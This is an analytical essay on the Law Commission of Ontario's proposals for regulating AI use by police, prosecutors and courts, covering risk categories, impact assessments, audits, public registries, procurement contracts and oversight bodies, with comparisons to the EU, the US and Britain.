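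Ontario has already tried province-wide rules for another disputed police practice. In 2016, it regulated street checks, often called carding, in which officers stop people and record their personal information. Justice Michael Tulloch reviewed the regulation in 2018 and found that recorded checks had fallen sharply. Some of that fall came before the regulation, because Toronto's police chief had suspended the practice in 2015. Tulloch also found that the rules were complicated and had confused officers. The experience suggests that binding rules can change what police do if officers can understand them.

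The best argument for using policy instead of legislation is that policy can change faster. A police board can change its policy at its next meeting, while a bill can take months or years, and legislators may not foresee what they need to regulate. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and legislators had to add such rules before passing the Act in 2024.

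Ontario could handle this by putting lasting duties in the statute and technical details in regulations. For example, the statute could require police to test any software that identifies people and to publish the results, and a regulation could set the testing method. The duty would still apply to products invented after the bill passed. Legislators should also set a fixed date for the basic duties to take effect, even if the cabinet has made no regulations, to avoid repeating the problem with EDSTA.

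A statute would not give police the skills to comply with it. In *AI in Criminal Justice: Why Governance Matters and How to Make it Work*, a Stanford Law School report, Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026) argued that many American police departments, prosecutors' offices and courts cannot evaluate AI tools rigorously, while vendors market to them directly. As a result, even well-meaning agencies struggle to apply changing standards. Small police services in Ontario may well have the same problem, which is a good reason for the province to test some AI tools centrally, whatever form its rules take.

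### Why judges are harder to regulate than police

Police get their powers from statutes and the common law, and a legislature with authority over the subject can narrow both. The Supreme Court held in *R. v. Campbell* (1999) that police investigating crimes are independent of the government but must still obey the law. Ontario can therefore tell local police which kinds of software they may use, as long as ministers do not direct particular investigations.

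Judges have constitutional protection that police lack. The Charter gives anyone charged with an offence the right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. In *Valente v. The Queen* (1985), which concerned an Ontario judge, the Supreme Court identified three parts of judicial independence: secure tenure, financial security, and control over administrative matters that directly affect judging, such as which judge hears a case.

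This protection matters for AI because the government is on one side of every criminal prosecution. The Attorney General is responsible for most of Ontario's Crown prosecutors and for the ministry that provides court staff and equipment. If that ministry chose the software that summarised evidence for judges, or could read what judges typed into it, the prosecution's side would have access to judges' work that the defence did not.

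Judges still have to apply the law that legislatures make. In *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco Canada Ltd.* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a statute did not violate judicial independence just because it changed the rules of evidence and procedure for certain lawsuits. Parliament could therefore forbid judges from detaining someone based on a risk score alone. A law that let officials inspect a judge's drafts or approve each use of a chatbot would be much harder to defend.

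The guarantees the Commission wants could draw the line in roughly the same place. The province could regulate what its ministry buys and how court staff use it for office work. Chief justices would decide which tools judges may use in deciding cases, and the ministry could not access judges' prompts and drafts. The province could still use the statute to ask each court to publish a list of its tools, which would fit the openness the Canadian Judicial Council already expects of courts in its guidelines.

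That leaves much of the detail to the courts, whose rules are uneven. Eleven courts told Mach that the council's guidelines shape their judges' approach to generative AI, but others had no AI policy yet. On 12 February 2026, the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *New Practice Directions on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extended the court's guidance to criminal cases, to make the use of AI in court more transparent, accurate and accountable. Such directions can be flexible. For example, a judge can override the court's *Consolidated Provincial Practice Direction for Criminal Proceedings* (2023), which covers criminal procedure generally, by order in a particular case.

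Richard Wagner, the Chief Justice of Canada, told Bronskill (2026) that AI might summarise documents but should never analyse the facts and law to reach a judgment. Quebec's courts went further and adopted something like the strong precautionary reading for themselves. Their guidelines tell judges not to use AI when in doubt, according to CFJC Today. The lawyer Dmitry Shniger objected, in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), that the guidelines list prohibitions without explaining how to use AI properly. His complaint is fair, because a rule that depends on doubt may lead cautious judges to give up harmless uses and may not restrain judges who are confident.

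### Reactions since October 2026

A search of news coverage on 6 December 2026, about six weeks after the Commission published its final report, found no response from the Ontario government, police organisations, civil liberties groups or bar associations. The search did not check each organisation's website, so it could have missed a statement there.

Legal media covered the report, mostly by explaining the recommendations or interviewing Fritsch. He gave a 42-minute interview to a legal education podcast, Law Syrup's *AI in Criminal Justice (with Ryan Fritsch)* (2026). The podcast is supported by the Law Foundation of Ontario, which also funds the Commission. The Canadian Bar Association's magazine published an article on the report, but this does not mean the association endorses the recommendations.

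Toronto police, two provincial ministries and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association have not responded publicly, although all had people on the project's advisory committee. Membership did not require them to endorse the result. Six weeks is a short time for a government to respond to 29 recommendations, so its silence is not a refusal. Police services could contribute most to the debate now, because they would carry many of the new duties and know which ones would slow an investigation.

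## How would AI systems be sorted by risk and assessed?

The Law Commission of Ontario wants the province to sort AI systems by risk, so that software that could lead to an innocent person being jailed faces stricter rules than software that corrects spelling. Its Recommendations 10 to 15 propose a framework of risk categories, the uses that belong in them, and measures to reduce harm. The legislation would make the categories mandatory, so a police service could not substitute a more lenient list of its own.

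Neither So's article nor the Commission's project page names the categories or lists the uses that would fall into each. The earlier consultation gives some idea of the choices. The Law Commission of Ontario (2025) asked the public whether the province should prohibit live facial recognition and predictive policing, and whether a ban should have exceptions, such as searches for missing people. It also asked whether safeguards should get stricter as risk rises.

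### How risk categories work

A risk-based law usually bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on a larger group and leaves most software largely unregulated. This is mainly to save effort. Ontario has 53 police services, and few of them could fully assess every app their officers use.

The Toronto police board's policy is the most detailed local example. The introductory Issue Paper, the Law Commission of Ontario's *LCO AI in Criminal Justice Paper 1 Introduction* (2025), reprinted its criteria:

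- Extreme risk, which police may not adopt, includes mass surveillance, software that predicts whether someone will offend, and any system without a qualified person in the loop.
- High risk includes facial recognition and tools that suggest where to send officers.
- Moderate risk includes tools whose bias or mistakes a human reviewer may find hard to spot.
- Low risk covers other tools that help officers sort or prioritise information about the public.
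- Minimal risk covers everything else.

Other police boards categorize risk differently. The Hamilton Police Services Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* refers to moderate, high and critical risk, while Durham's 2024 policy had no risk categories. With one provincial list, vendors would know what evidence every police service needed, and residents could compare their own service with neighbouring ones.

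Any such list has to combine how likely an error is, how much harm it does and how often police use the tool. In an invented example, a transcription tool makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 recordings, and police use it 100,000 times a year. A face search leads police to the wrong person in 1 of every 100 searches, and they run 500 a year. Each face search is ten times as likely to go wrong, but the transcription tool makes 100 serious errors a year, while the face search makes 5. Most people would still put the face search in the higher category because a wrongful arrest is usually worse than a misquotation, which is a judgment about harm that can't be derived from error counts.

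### Does the risk belong to the tool or to its use?

Sorting by product is simple because police know what they have bought, but it works badly for software with several uses. The same facial recognition program can identify an unconscious patient, find a murder suspect or record who attended a protest.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) groups AI tools by the job they do and the decision they inform. It found that risks to equity were concentrated in high-stakes functions. General-purpose chatbots strengthen the case for this approach, because one subscription can be used for anything from a lunch menu to a witness statement, and a rating of the product alone cannot distinguish between those uses. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases* (Thorne, 2026) reports that police forces in England and Wales were using commercial AI systems for both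 office work and case files when they were told in October 2026 to pause some of the case-file uses, including preparing court statements.

Classifying each use takes more work, and officers have to recognise when they have moved from one use to another. Some problems also lie in the tool itself. Toronto's policy puts any system trained on illegally obtained data in the extreme category, however police want to use it. Ontario could reasonably classify each use and also rule out any product that has one of a few specified defects.

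Police can also find new uses for a technology after approval, as Edmonton police did when they went from mugshot searches to body cameras. A useful rule in the European Union's AI Act gives an organisation the duties of a system's maker if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Ontario could require police to classify a system again whenever they add a purpose, data source or group of people.

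Software already in use also needs to be assessed. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) ends with a phase of ongoing management and reassessment, and the Council's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) lists separate guidance for systems that agencies have already deployed. If Ontario's law covered only new purchases, the facial recognition network that Peel, York and Halton share could go unassessed for years.

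### Who decides the category?

Toronto's experience illustrates the risk of letting police classify their own tools. In January 2024, Toronto police disclosed five AI systems and rated only their mugshot search as high-risk. They rated a fingerprint identification system, two licence plate readers and a video tool that recognises objects as low-risk. But under the police board's policy, a system is high-risk if it could help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning, and police acknowledged that these technologies could do so. The Law Commission of Ontario recounts that the Ontario Human Rights Commission and the province's privacy commissioner objected.

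Police could answer that fingerprint systems are decades old and that courts understand them. Those are fair reasons to write an exception into the policy, but they don't justify ignoring its wording. The rating also mattered in practice because low-risk tools do not need the board's approval.

Another assessor might have rated plate readers very differently. In March 2024, the American government told federal agencies to presume that tracking vehicles over time, including with plate readers, affected people's rights or safety. This presumption gave agencies extra duties, such as monitoring for discrimination. The Trump administration withdrew the policy in January 2025, which shows how easily a government can undo rules that are not in a statute.

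Vendors know more than police about how a system works, but they have a commercial interest in a low rating. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argued that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that responsibility should lie with whoever can best prevent the harm. For police software, that means vendors and police should share responsibility, because only the vendor can explain how it trained the system and only the police know whose faces they plan to search for.

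The simplest arrangement would have the statute set the risk category for common tools, such as facial recognition and licence plate readers. Police would propose a category for anything new, and an outside supervisor could overrule them.

### What the European Union bans and what it regulates

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the obvious comparison because it covers police and courts directly. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The bans on unacceptable uses have applied since February 2025, and three of them matter most for policing.

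Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Police must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency, they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours.

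The Act also prohibits using only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. This rules out only some predictive policing. Software may still support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime, and forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban, so a European city could probably run a system like Vancouver's GeoDASH. The third ban covers building a face database by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview AI does.

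High-risk systems are legal but regulated. They include risk scores for reoffending that use more than profiling, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, and software that helps judges research facts and law. Makers must manage risks throughout the system's life, test their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Searching stored images for a suspect is also high-risk. Police generally need authorisation for these searches within 48 hours, except when they first identify a potential suspect from facts linked to the crime. They may not make a decision that harms someone based on the match alone.

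Those duties are taking effect later than the bans. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. EU legislators provisionally agreed on the proposal in May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The deal set December 2027 as the date for systems of the kind police and courts use. The Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply. In May 2026, almost two years after the Act became law, the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems.

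Ontario could use the same structure on a different timetable, because it has far fewer systems to classify and could name them in the statute instead of leaving the hard cases to later guidelines.

### Two American experiments with facial recognition

The Law Commission of Ontario noted that more than 30 American state and municipal laws limited or banned police use of facial recognition by November 2024. Maryland's is among the most detailed. Since October 2024, its police have been allowed to use the software only to investigate listed crimes, most of them serious, such as violent offences and human trafficking. They may not use it for live identification. A match cannot be the only basis for an arrest, and prosecutors must tell the defence about it.

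The New Orleans city council banned police from using facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it again in 2022 for investigating certain violent crimes. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that officers had been getting live alerts on their phones for two years from more than 200 cameras owned by a private non-profit. The 2022 ordinance did not allow such general scanning, and the police chief paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

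The Policing Project's *Our Framework*, a model law from a centre at New York University, addresses this loophole by covering police use of privately owned AI tools. Ontario's definition should do the same, because a rule about systems that police "buy" or "operate" would not cover a shopping centre's AI system that sends them alerts.

### What an impact assessment asks

A category tells police how much checking a system needs. An impact assessment does the checking, by making them write down what the system is for, whom it could harm and what they will do about it. The Commission and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published one in November 2024, the *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment*. It is voluntary and any organisation in the province can use it. The first part looks for discrimination:

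1. What is the system meant to do, and for whom?
2. Is it at high risk of violating human rights, given the decisions it affects and the people involved?
3. Does it treat people differently on grounds such as race, sex or disability, whether by design or in its results?
4. If so, does human rights law permit the difference?
5. Can it accommodate people with different needs?

The second part covers the response. The organisation names the people responsible for human rights reviews, checks the quality of its data, and decides what to disclose and how to explain the system's output. It then consults the people affected, tests the system and sets dates for reviewing it.

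A transcription tool is a good test of the third question because it looks harmless. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Today's software makes fewer errors, but a police service should still test it on the accents its officers hear in interviews. If the gap remained, the service might have to move the tool to a higher risk category or have a person transcribe some of the recordings.

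The 2024 assessment deals with human rights law, but a criminal case also raises questions about whether police have legal authority for the search, whether the accused will learn that software was involved, and whether the defence could reproduce the result a year later. The Commission asked in its consultation whether a mandatory assessment should also cover privacy and procedural fairness. It should, because police could search people's faces unlawfully even with a system that treats every racial group equally.

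The federal government already requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for many of its automated systems. The Law Commission of Ontario praised it as a leading example but noted that it does not apply to federal law enforcement agencies.

### What auditing adds after launch

An assessment before launch is partly a forecast. An audit checks that forecast against what happened, using a log of each use, regular samples of the output and a rule for when to stop.

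Auditors need a large sample to reliably detect a change in a tool's error rate. Suppose a tool makes serious errors in 2% of documents, and a software update raises this to 4%. An auditor who checks 200 documents a month would expect four errors before the update and eight after it. But even without an update, about one month in twenty would have eight or more errors by chance, so the auditor could not be sure that anything had changed. With 1,000 documents a month, the expected number would rise from 20 to 40, and 40 errors would almost never occur by chance without a change in the error rate. Small police services may never have that many documents, which is a reason to pool their results across the province.

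Audits can also check how people use the system. Auditors could use a face-search system's log to check whether officers had searched for shoplifters when the rules allowed searches only for violent crimes, or whether the same analyst had approved every match.

Utah signed a US$20.7 million contract for a crime-detection system called Banjo, but auditors later found that it lacked the AI capabilities its maker had promised, according to The Justice Gap, a British magazine about law. A demonstration on Utah's own data before the state signed might have revealed this for much less money.

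### Three tools, side by side

The table below is illustrative and uses Toronto's and the EU's risk categories because both are public. The placements are not official rulings, although Toronto police did rate their own mugshot search as high-risk.

| | Transcribing interviews | Searching stored photographs | Live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Those whom police record | Everyone in the gallery | Everyone who walks past |
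| Toronto category | Low, or moderate if errors are hard to notice | High | Extreme if it counts as mass surveillance, otherwise high |
| EU category | Probably not high-risk | High-risk | Banned, with exceptions |
| Main question before launch | Does it misquote some accents more often? | How does it perform on blurred images, for each racial group? | Is there legal authority, and would a less intrusive method work? |
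| Main safeguard | Keep the recording and check every quotation against it | Require independent evidence before an arrest | Require a judge's approval, a short watchlist and immediate deletion of other faces |
| What to audit | Serious errors in a random sample | Wrong candidates, by racial group | False alerts, by racial group, and what officers did next |
| What would change the category | Using it to judge whether a witness is lying | Adding driver's licence photographs | Limiting it to a search for one missing child |

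Under these placements, a police service could start transcribing after a short test. The photograph search would need a full assessment and outside approval. Live facial recognition could not start unless it fell under an exception.

The risk category for live facial recognition is the most open to argument. Toronto's policy defines mass surveillance as monitoring "a population or a significant component" of one. Police could argue that scanning one street for an afternoon does not meet that definition, and a civil liberties lawyer could reply that it does because the scan covers 20,000 faces. A provincial statute could prevent this dispute by naming live facial recognition instead of using a general phrase.

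### Ban it, or allow it with safeguards?

In March 2024, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group and the Privacy and Access Council of Canada endorsed a call for Parliament to prohibit AI uses with unacceptable risks, including facial recognition in public places. The case for a ban applies even if the software is perfectly accurate, because police could use it to follow anyone through a city, and people who knew this might avoid a protest or a clinic. A ban is also easy to understand, while safeguards depend on officers following procedures that few outsiders can see.

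Mark Rowley, who leads London's Metropolitan Police, took the other side in June 2026, saying that police should not have to wait for legislation each time they want to use a new technology. Replying for the civil liberties group Liberty in *Police use of AI*, Cardoso (2026) agreed that a new law for every tool would be impractical, but objected that forces had spent years introducing AI without any governance or oversight. By then, researchers had identified more than 70 AI tools that police in England and Wales were using.

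In 2019 the Ontario Human Rights Commission said that predictive policing could benefit public safety with good data, good decisions and appropriate deployment. It wanted police to assess the software before buying it, and to change or abandon it if the results were discriminatory.

New York University's Policing Project would reverse the usual default by making police facial recognition illegal unless an elected body authorises it for a limited pilot period. Police would need a warrant for each search and could use the software only for serious crimes or to identify people who are missing, dead or incapacitated. The project would also ban its use for surveillance. The New York City police department's much looser policy allows a search whenever there is a basis to believe that someone has committed any crime, although a match alone cannot justify an arrest.

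Much of this disagreement arises because people object to different things. Someone who worries mainly about false matches can accept live facial recognition once tests show that it makes few mistakes, but someone who objects to the surveillance itself will find a more accurate system worse. Tests and audits can help to settle concerns about accuracy, but legislators have to decide whether the surveillance is acceptable.

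Evidence that police break rules doesn't clearly favour either side. American departments have ignored their own safeguards, but New Orleans police also went beyond a law that banned most uses. The best starting point for Ontario is probably a ban on live facial recognition with a few exceptions written into the statute. Legislators can widen an exception later if trials elsewhere show large benefits, but removing a camera network is much harder once police have paid for it and built their routines around it.

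Safeguards make more sense than a ban for searches of stored photographs, because police are looking for one person after a crime, an analyst has time to check the result, and there is decent evidence that the software produces leads.

### Do impact assessments change decisions?

There is little direct evidence about AI in policing, but older kinds of assessment give reasons for caution. Governments have required environmental impact assessments since the 1970s. Cashmore and colleagues (2004), in *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness*, reviewed the research and concluded that the assessments had a limited influence on whether and how projects went ahead, mainly because officials did not build them into their decisions.

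Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from just 18. The law lets employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough role in hiring to be covered, so an employer without an audit may have broken the law or may have concluded that the law did not apply. Ontario would have the same problem if police could classify a tool as low-risk without anyone checking.

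A case from Wales is the best evidence that assessments can matter. South Wales Police had completed a data protection assessment before using live facial recognition, but Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged its use in court. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the assessment was deficient and that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force stopped using the technology. South Wales and London police then commissioned the independent tests that the National Physical Laboratory published in 2023.

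The original assessment had not led police to run those tests. Police ran them after a court ruling enforced a legal duty, and Bridges could bring the case because he knew that police were scanning people in Cardiff. An assessment also has to come before the decision, which Ottawa's privacy assessment did not. Ontario's statute could fix that by requiring police to publish the assessment before their board votes on the contract.

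## Who would oversee the systems, and what would the public be told?

In Recommendations 16 to 20, the Law Commission of Ontario proposes a dedicated body to supervise AI in criminal justice, a public AI registry, standardised risk assessments, and rules on procurement and digital sovereignty. Until the new body exists, the Inspector General of Policing, the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency and other institutions would take on extra reporting, oversight and advisory work.

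### What existing bodies can do

Four provincial bodies could each check part of what police do with AI. None of them covers the RCMP.

| Body | Whom it covers | Main powers | Limits with an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector General of Policing | Local police services, their boards and the OPP | Inspect records and premises, order compliance, and suspend or remove chiefs or board members who ignore an order | Enforces policing law, which has no specific standards for AI |
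| Law Enforcement Complaints Agency | Officers in local services and the OPP | Investigate misconduct and review systemic problems | Deals with officers' conduct, so vendors and most civilian analysts fall outside its mandate |
| Information and Privacy Commissioner | Provincial and municipal public bodies, including police and ministries | Order the release of records and stop unlawful collection of personal information | Cannot ban software just because it is inaccurate |
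| Ontario Human Rights Commission | Anyone providing services, jobs or housing in Ontario | Hold inquiries, demand documents and bring cases to the human rights tribunal | Cannot itself order police to change a system |

The Inspector General has the strongest powers over a police service. Ontario's policing statute, in force since April 2024, requires police to comply with the Charter and the Human Rights Code. An inspector could therefore already ask whether a service had tested its facial recognition software for racial bias, but a breach would be hard to prove without a rule requiring such a test. The province could add that rule to the policing regulations without passing a new statute.

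The Inspector General's office is an arm's-length division of the Ministry of the Solicitor General, which is also responsible for the OPP. McPhail and colleagues criticised a similar arrangement in the failed federal AI bill, which would have placed its AI commissioner in the ministry that promotes the AI industry. The privacy commissioner is an officer of the legislature and is therefore more independent.

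Someone arrested after a false facial recognition match could ask the complaints agency to investigate a detective who ignored a rule requiring other evidence. If the detective had followed a bad rule, the agency might find no misconduct, and a complaint about the rule itself would go to the Inspector General. The agency can also examine a practice across the province, as its predecessor did with strip searches in 2019. It could review facial recognition in the same way, but police would not have to accept its recommendations.

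The privacy commissioner's objection to Toronto's risk ratings was only advice, and McPhail and colleagues could not tell whether it changed anything. Since July 2025 the commissioner has had wider powers to review and correct privacy practices at provincial bodies such as the OPP, but not at local police services. The Human Rights Commission can investigate more deeply, but its inquiry into Toronto police took from 2017 to 2023, long enough for a vendor to replace its algorithm several times.

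### Who checks the Crown?

None of the police oversight bodies covers Crown prosecutors. If a prosecutor used Microsoft Copilot to summarise a file and the summary left out a witness's doubts, neither the Inspector General nor the complaints agency could investigate.

Other institutions cover small parts of the problem. The Law Society can discipline a prosecutor who misleads a court. The privacy commissioner oversees the ministry's handling of personal information, but Ontario's access law excludes prosecution records until the case is over. The provincial Ombudsman investigates complaints about ministries but may not review what Crown counsel do in legal proceedings. The Auditor General can examine how the ministry buys and manages software, and in 2024 reviewed the Ontario government's use of AI. None of them routinely tests whether the software's summaries for prosecutors are accurate.

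Judicial independence makes judges a separate case. The Canadian Judicial Council and its Ontario counterpart handle complaints about judges, but neither approves software.

This gap is one of the best arguments for a new oversight body. A body with the broad reach that the Law Commission of Ontario (2024) sought for Bill 194 could check the tools that the Attorney General's ministry gives its prosecutors. It would have to leave decisions about individual prosecutions alone, because the Crown makes those independently.

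### What a useful registry entry would contain

The public would learn very little from a list of product names. An entry needs to cover what police may do with the software, how well it works and how often they use it. This example is invented.

| Item | Entry for a mugshot search |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 4.2, installed in March |
| Permitted use | Identifying suspects in listed serious crimes, with no live scanning |
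| Legal authority | The statute police rely on, with a link to the impact assessment |
| Data searched | 900,000 mugshots, with no driver's licence photographs |
| Test results | Found the right person in 71% of searches using poor-quality images, with false match rates for each racial group |
| Use last year | 1,400 searches and 610 names given to investigators, of which 22 proved wrong |
| Changes | Match threshold lowered in June, with the reason and new test results |
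| Contract | Supplier, cost, end date and the country where the data is stored |
| Complaints | Whom to contact about a suspected error |

Before the final report, McPhail and colleagues asked whether a registry should also disclose training data and give independent auditors access to a system's output. The public entry should include a general description of the training data, since a buyer needs to know whether the vendor obtained the data lawfully. Only auditors should see the output, because it would include the names and faces of people police never charged.

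### How much should police keep secret?

Police have good reason to keep some information secret. If a car theft ring knew that licence plate readers covered two of the three roads out of a town, it would take the third. Publishing a watchlist could warn someone on it to leave the country, and publishing details of a system's security could help a hacker.

Ontario law already protects such information. Under the province's access statutes, police can withhold a record if its release could reasonably be expected to reveal an investigative technique in use. A compelling public interest can override some exemptions, including the one for trade secrets, but not this one. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that limit in 2010. But the privacy commissioner's office has ruled that the exemption does not normally protect a technique the public already knows about.

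That distinction makes sense for the registry too. Most people know that police can search mugshots, so disclosing that a service uses software to do it would help criminals little, and disclosing the software's error rate would help them even less. Edmonton police announced their facial recognition trial in a press release, which suggests they did not think publicity would ruin it.

Secrecy has also let police avoid questions they should have answered. McPhail and colleagues gave three examples from Canada: spyware, Clearview AI, and devices that locate phones by imitating mobile phone towers. Police bought and used all three for long periods before journalists revealed them to the public. Ontario has promised "no AI in secret" in its AI principles.

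The registry should therefore publish every system's purpose, rules, test results and yearly totals. Police could give camera locations, watchlists and details of current operations to the supervisor in confidence. If police wanted to withhold a whole entry, the supervisor should have to agree and set a date to review the decision. Otherwise the OPP could keep its use of Gotham out of the registry for the same reason it gives now.

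### Registers that already exist

Ontario would have a federal example to work from. In November 2025, the federal government published its first AI register, which listed more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The register shows that a government can produce a broad list fairly quickly. Its entries describe what each system does, who developed it and whether it uses personal information, but they have no standard field for error rates.

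New York City is a closer comparison. The city council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act in 2020 despite opposition from the police department, which argued that the law would help criminals and terrorists. The act requires the department to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, covering its capabilities, data retention, training, internal audits and possible unequal effects on different groups. The department published 36 policies in 2021. The city's inspector general for the police must audit compliance every year.

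The first review, in 2022, found the policies too generic to audit effectively, according to McPhail and colleagues. An auditor can check the log if a policy requires two analysts to approve each match, but has no way to test a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Ontario should specify the fields of its registry in a regulation and give the supervisor power to reject vague entries.

### What the annual reports would add

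According to So, the Commission wants police to report to the Inspector General and the complaints agency, which would publish an annual examination of AI use by law enforcement. This would show what police did with the systems described in a registry.

Raw error totals could mislead readers. Suppose one police service reports 40 wrong names from facial recognition and another reports 12. If the first service's analysts gave investigators 400 names and the second's gave only 60, the first has the lower error rate, at 10% compared with 20%. The reports need both the number of wrong names and the total number given to investigators. They also need to explain how police discovered the errors, because a service that never checks its matches will report almost none.

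If a small police service used a tool only twice in a year, a detailed public entry might identify the people involved. The Inspector General could publish combined results for several small services and still examine each service's results privately.

McPhail and colleagues also suggested annual public reporting on the number and kind of requests judges receive to authorise AI tools. These figures could show whether judges ever refused. They would not cover searches that police make without asking a judge, which currently include most uses of facial recognition on mugshots. The main reports would have to count those searches too.

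The proposed reports seem to cover only law enforcement. Crown offices would need a similar reporting duty, perhaps through the Attorney General's ministry, or the public would still know very little about how prosecutors use AI.

### How a contract can block an audit

A purchase contract can prevent a police service from answering an auditor's questions. It may make test results confidential or forbid the service from studying how the software works. Some commercial software licences ban customers from publishing performance tests without the vendor's permission. Others let the vendor install updates without notice.

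Police agreements to keep a product secret can take priority over a prosecution. To obtain phone-tracking devices, some American police departments signed agreements that required them to keep the devices secret and, if the FBI asked, to seek the dismissal of a criminal case rather than reveal information about them.

Ontario could avoid this by requiring every contract to include:

- access for the supervisor and for experts appointed by a court
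- permission to test the software and publish the results
- notice before any update that could change the output, and access to the old version for comparison
- complete logs, which police can keep after the contract ends
- a ban on using police data to train other products without written approval

*Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition from the British civil liberties group Liberty, says "If you can't audit it, you can't use it" and calls for a traceable record of how each system reaches a decision. Such a record may be impossible for a neural network, because nobody can fully explain how one works. Police can still record the image, software version, threshold, candidates and analyst's decision, and auditors can measure how often the result is wrong.

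Vendors may refuse such terms, a concern McPhail and colleagues raised about requiring companies to describe their training data before they bid. A single police service has little bargaining power, but vendors would find it harder to reject one standard contract for the whole province. Ontario might still lose some bidders, but a product that nobody can inspect is a poor choice for producing evidence.

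### What digital sovereignty means for police data

The Commission's project page lists digital sovereignty among the requirements for AI in criminal justice but does not define it. The term usually means that a country keeps control over its data and essential computer systems. This matters in practice for Ontario because police buy much of their software from American and French companies.

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Canada. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, but said this had not happened.

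The risk depends on who can read the data. If police run the software on their own computers and the vendor has no access, a foreign order to the vendor may produce nothing. Encryption also helps if only police hold the key, but an AI service usually has to decrypt a recording before transcribing it. Requiring a Canadian data centre therefore protects the data less than denying the vendor access to it.

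Police can also lose control of data through ordinary sharing. CBA National Magazine reported that several advocacy groups have claimed Los Angeles police shared data from Flock Safety's licence plate readers with US immigration authorities. An Ontario contract and the registry should both name every outside agency that can search the data.

Buying only from Canadian companies would reduce some of these risks, but it could leave police with less accurate software or none at all. A better approach would be to set strict terms for all vendors and keep the most sensitive data, such as face templates and informants' names, on systems that police control. First Nations also assert rights over data about their communities, so a provincial rule on sovereignty should involve them in deciding who may hold and use that data.

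### What Britain has considered

British politicians have debated similar questions for several years. In *Technology Rules?* (2022), the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee counted more than 30 public bodies and programmes with a role in governing new technology in the justice system. It recommended that an independent national body set scientific standards and certify each tool before police used it, with police forces free to choose among certified products. The government rejected the proposal.

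The government has since taken some steps in this direction. In December 2025, it consulted on a single regulator for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. A month later, it announced more than £115 million over three years for police AI, including Police.AI, a national centre that would test AI tools, help forces adopt them and publish a register. A centre with that much money could test products far better than a single force can. But it would also be responsible for spreading AI through the police, so it would be poorly placed to tell forces to stop using it. Liberty wants an independent regulator with the money and power to enforce its standards.

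A different proposal is to create a single AI regulator for the whole economy. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of Britain's House of Lords, has introduced a bill for an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported such gaps in September 2026. It found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, so some people who are harmed will get no redress.

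If a speech recognition product failed in hospitals, a general regulator could notice before police bought it. But it would also have to deal with banks, schools and employers, and might have few staff who understood criminal investigations. The specialised body that the Lords committee proposed is the better model for Ontario, because an error in a criminal case can put someone in jail and the evidence has to satisfy a court.

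Some British oversight is local. A panel of independent experts will scrutinise Cambridgeshire police's use of AI, according to *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026). Local panels can ask what residents will accept, but it would be wasteful for each to test the same software.

### A new body or more powers for the old ones?

Giving existing bodies wider mandates would be faster than creating a new one. The Inspector General already has inspectors and the power to give orders, and the privacy commissioner knows the law on personal data. A new body would need a statute, a budget and staff with scarce technical skills. It could confuse people about where to complain.

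But the existing bodies would still each handle only part of the problem. If a false match led to an arrest, the Inspector General might look at the police procedure, the privacy commissioner at the database, and the Human Rights Commission at racial bias. Nobody would be responsible for testing the algorithm or for tracking the match once it reached the Crown's file.

Central testing would also save work. In an invented example, Ontario's 53 police services each use eight AI systems, making 424 systems based on only 40 different products. If every service needed three weeks of a specialist's time to assess each system, the assessments would take 1,272 weeks, or a year's work for about 28 specialists. If one body spent three weeks on each product and two days on how each service used it, they would take about 290 weeks, or a year's work for between six and seven specialists. Some products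 would need more local testing, but the saving would still be large.

McPhail and colleagues suggested an independent office of technology assessment that would certify AI tools and keep checking them. They mentioned the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995, as a possible model. That office advised legislators and could not have ordered a police department to stop using a tool. Its closure shows that independent experts need secure funding, particularly if the government that funds them dislikes their findings.

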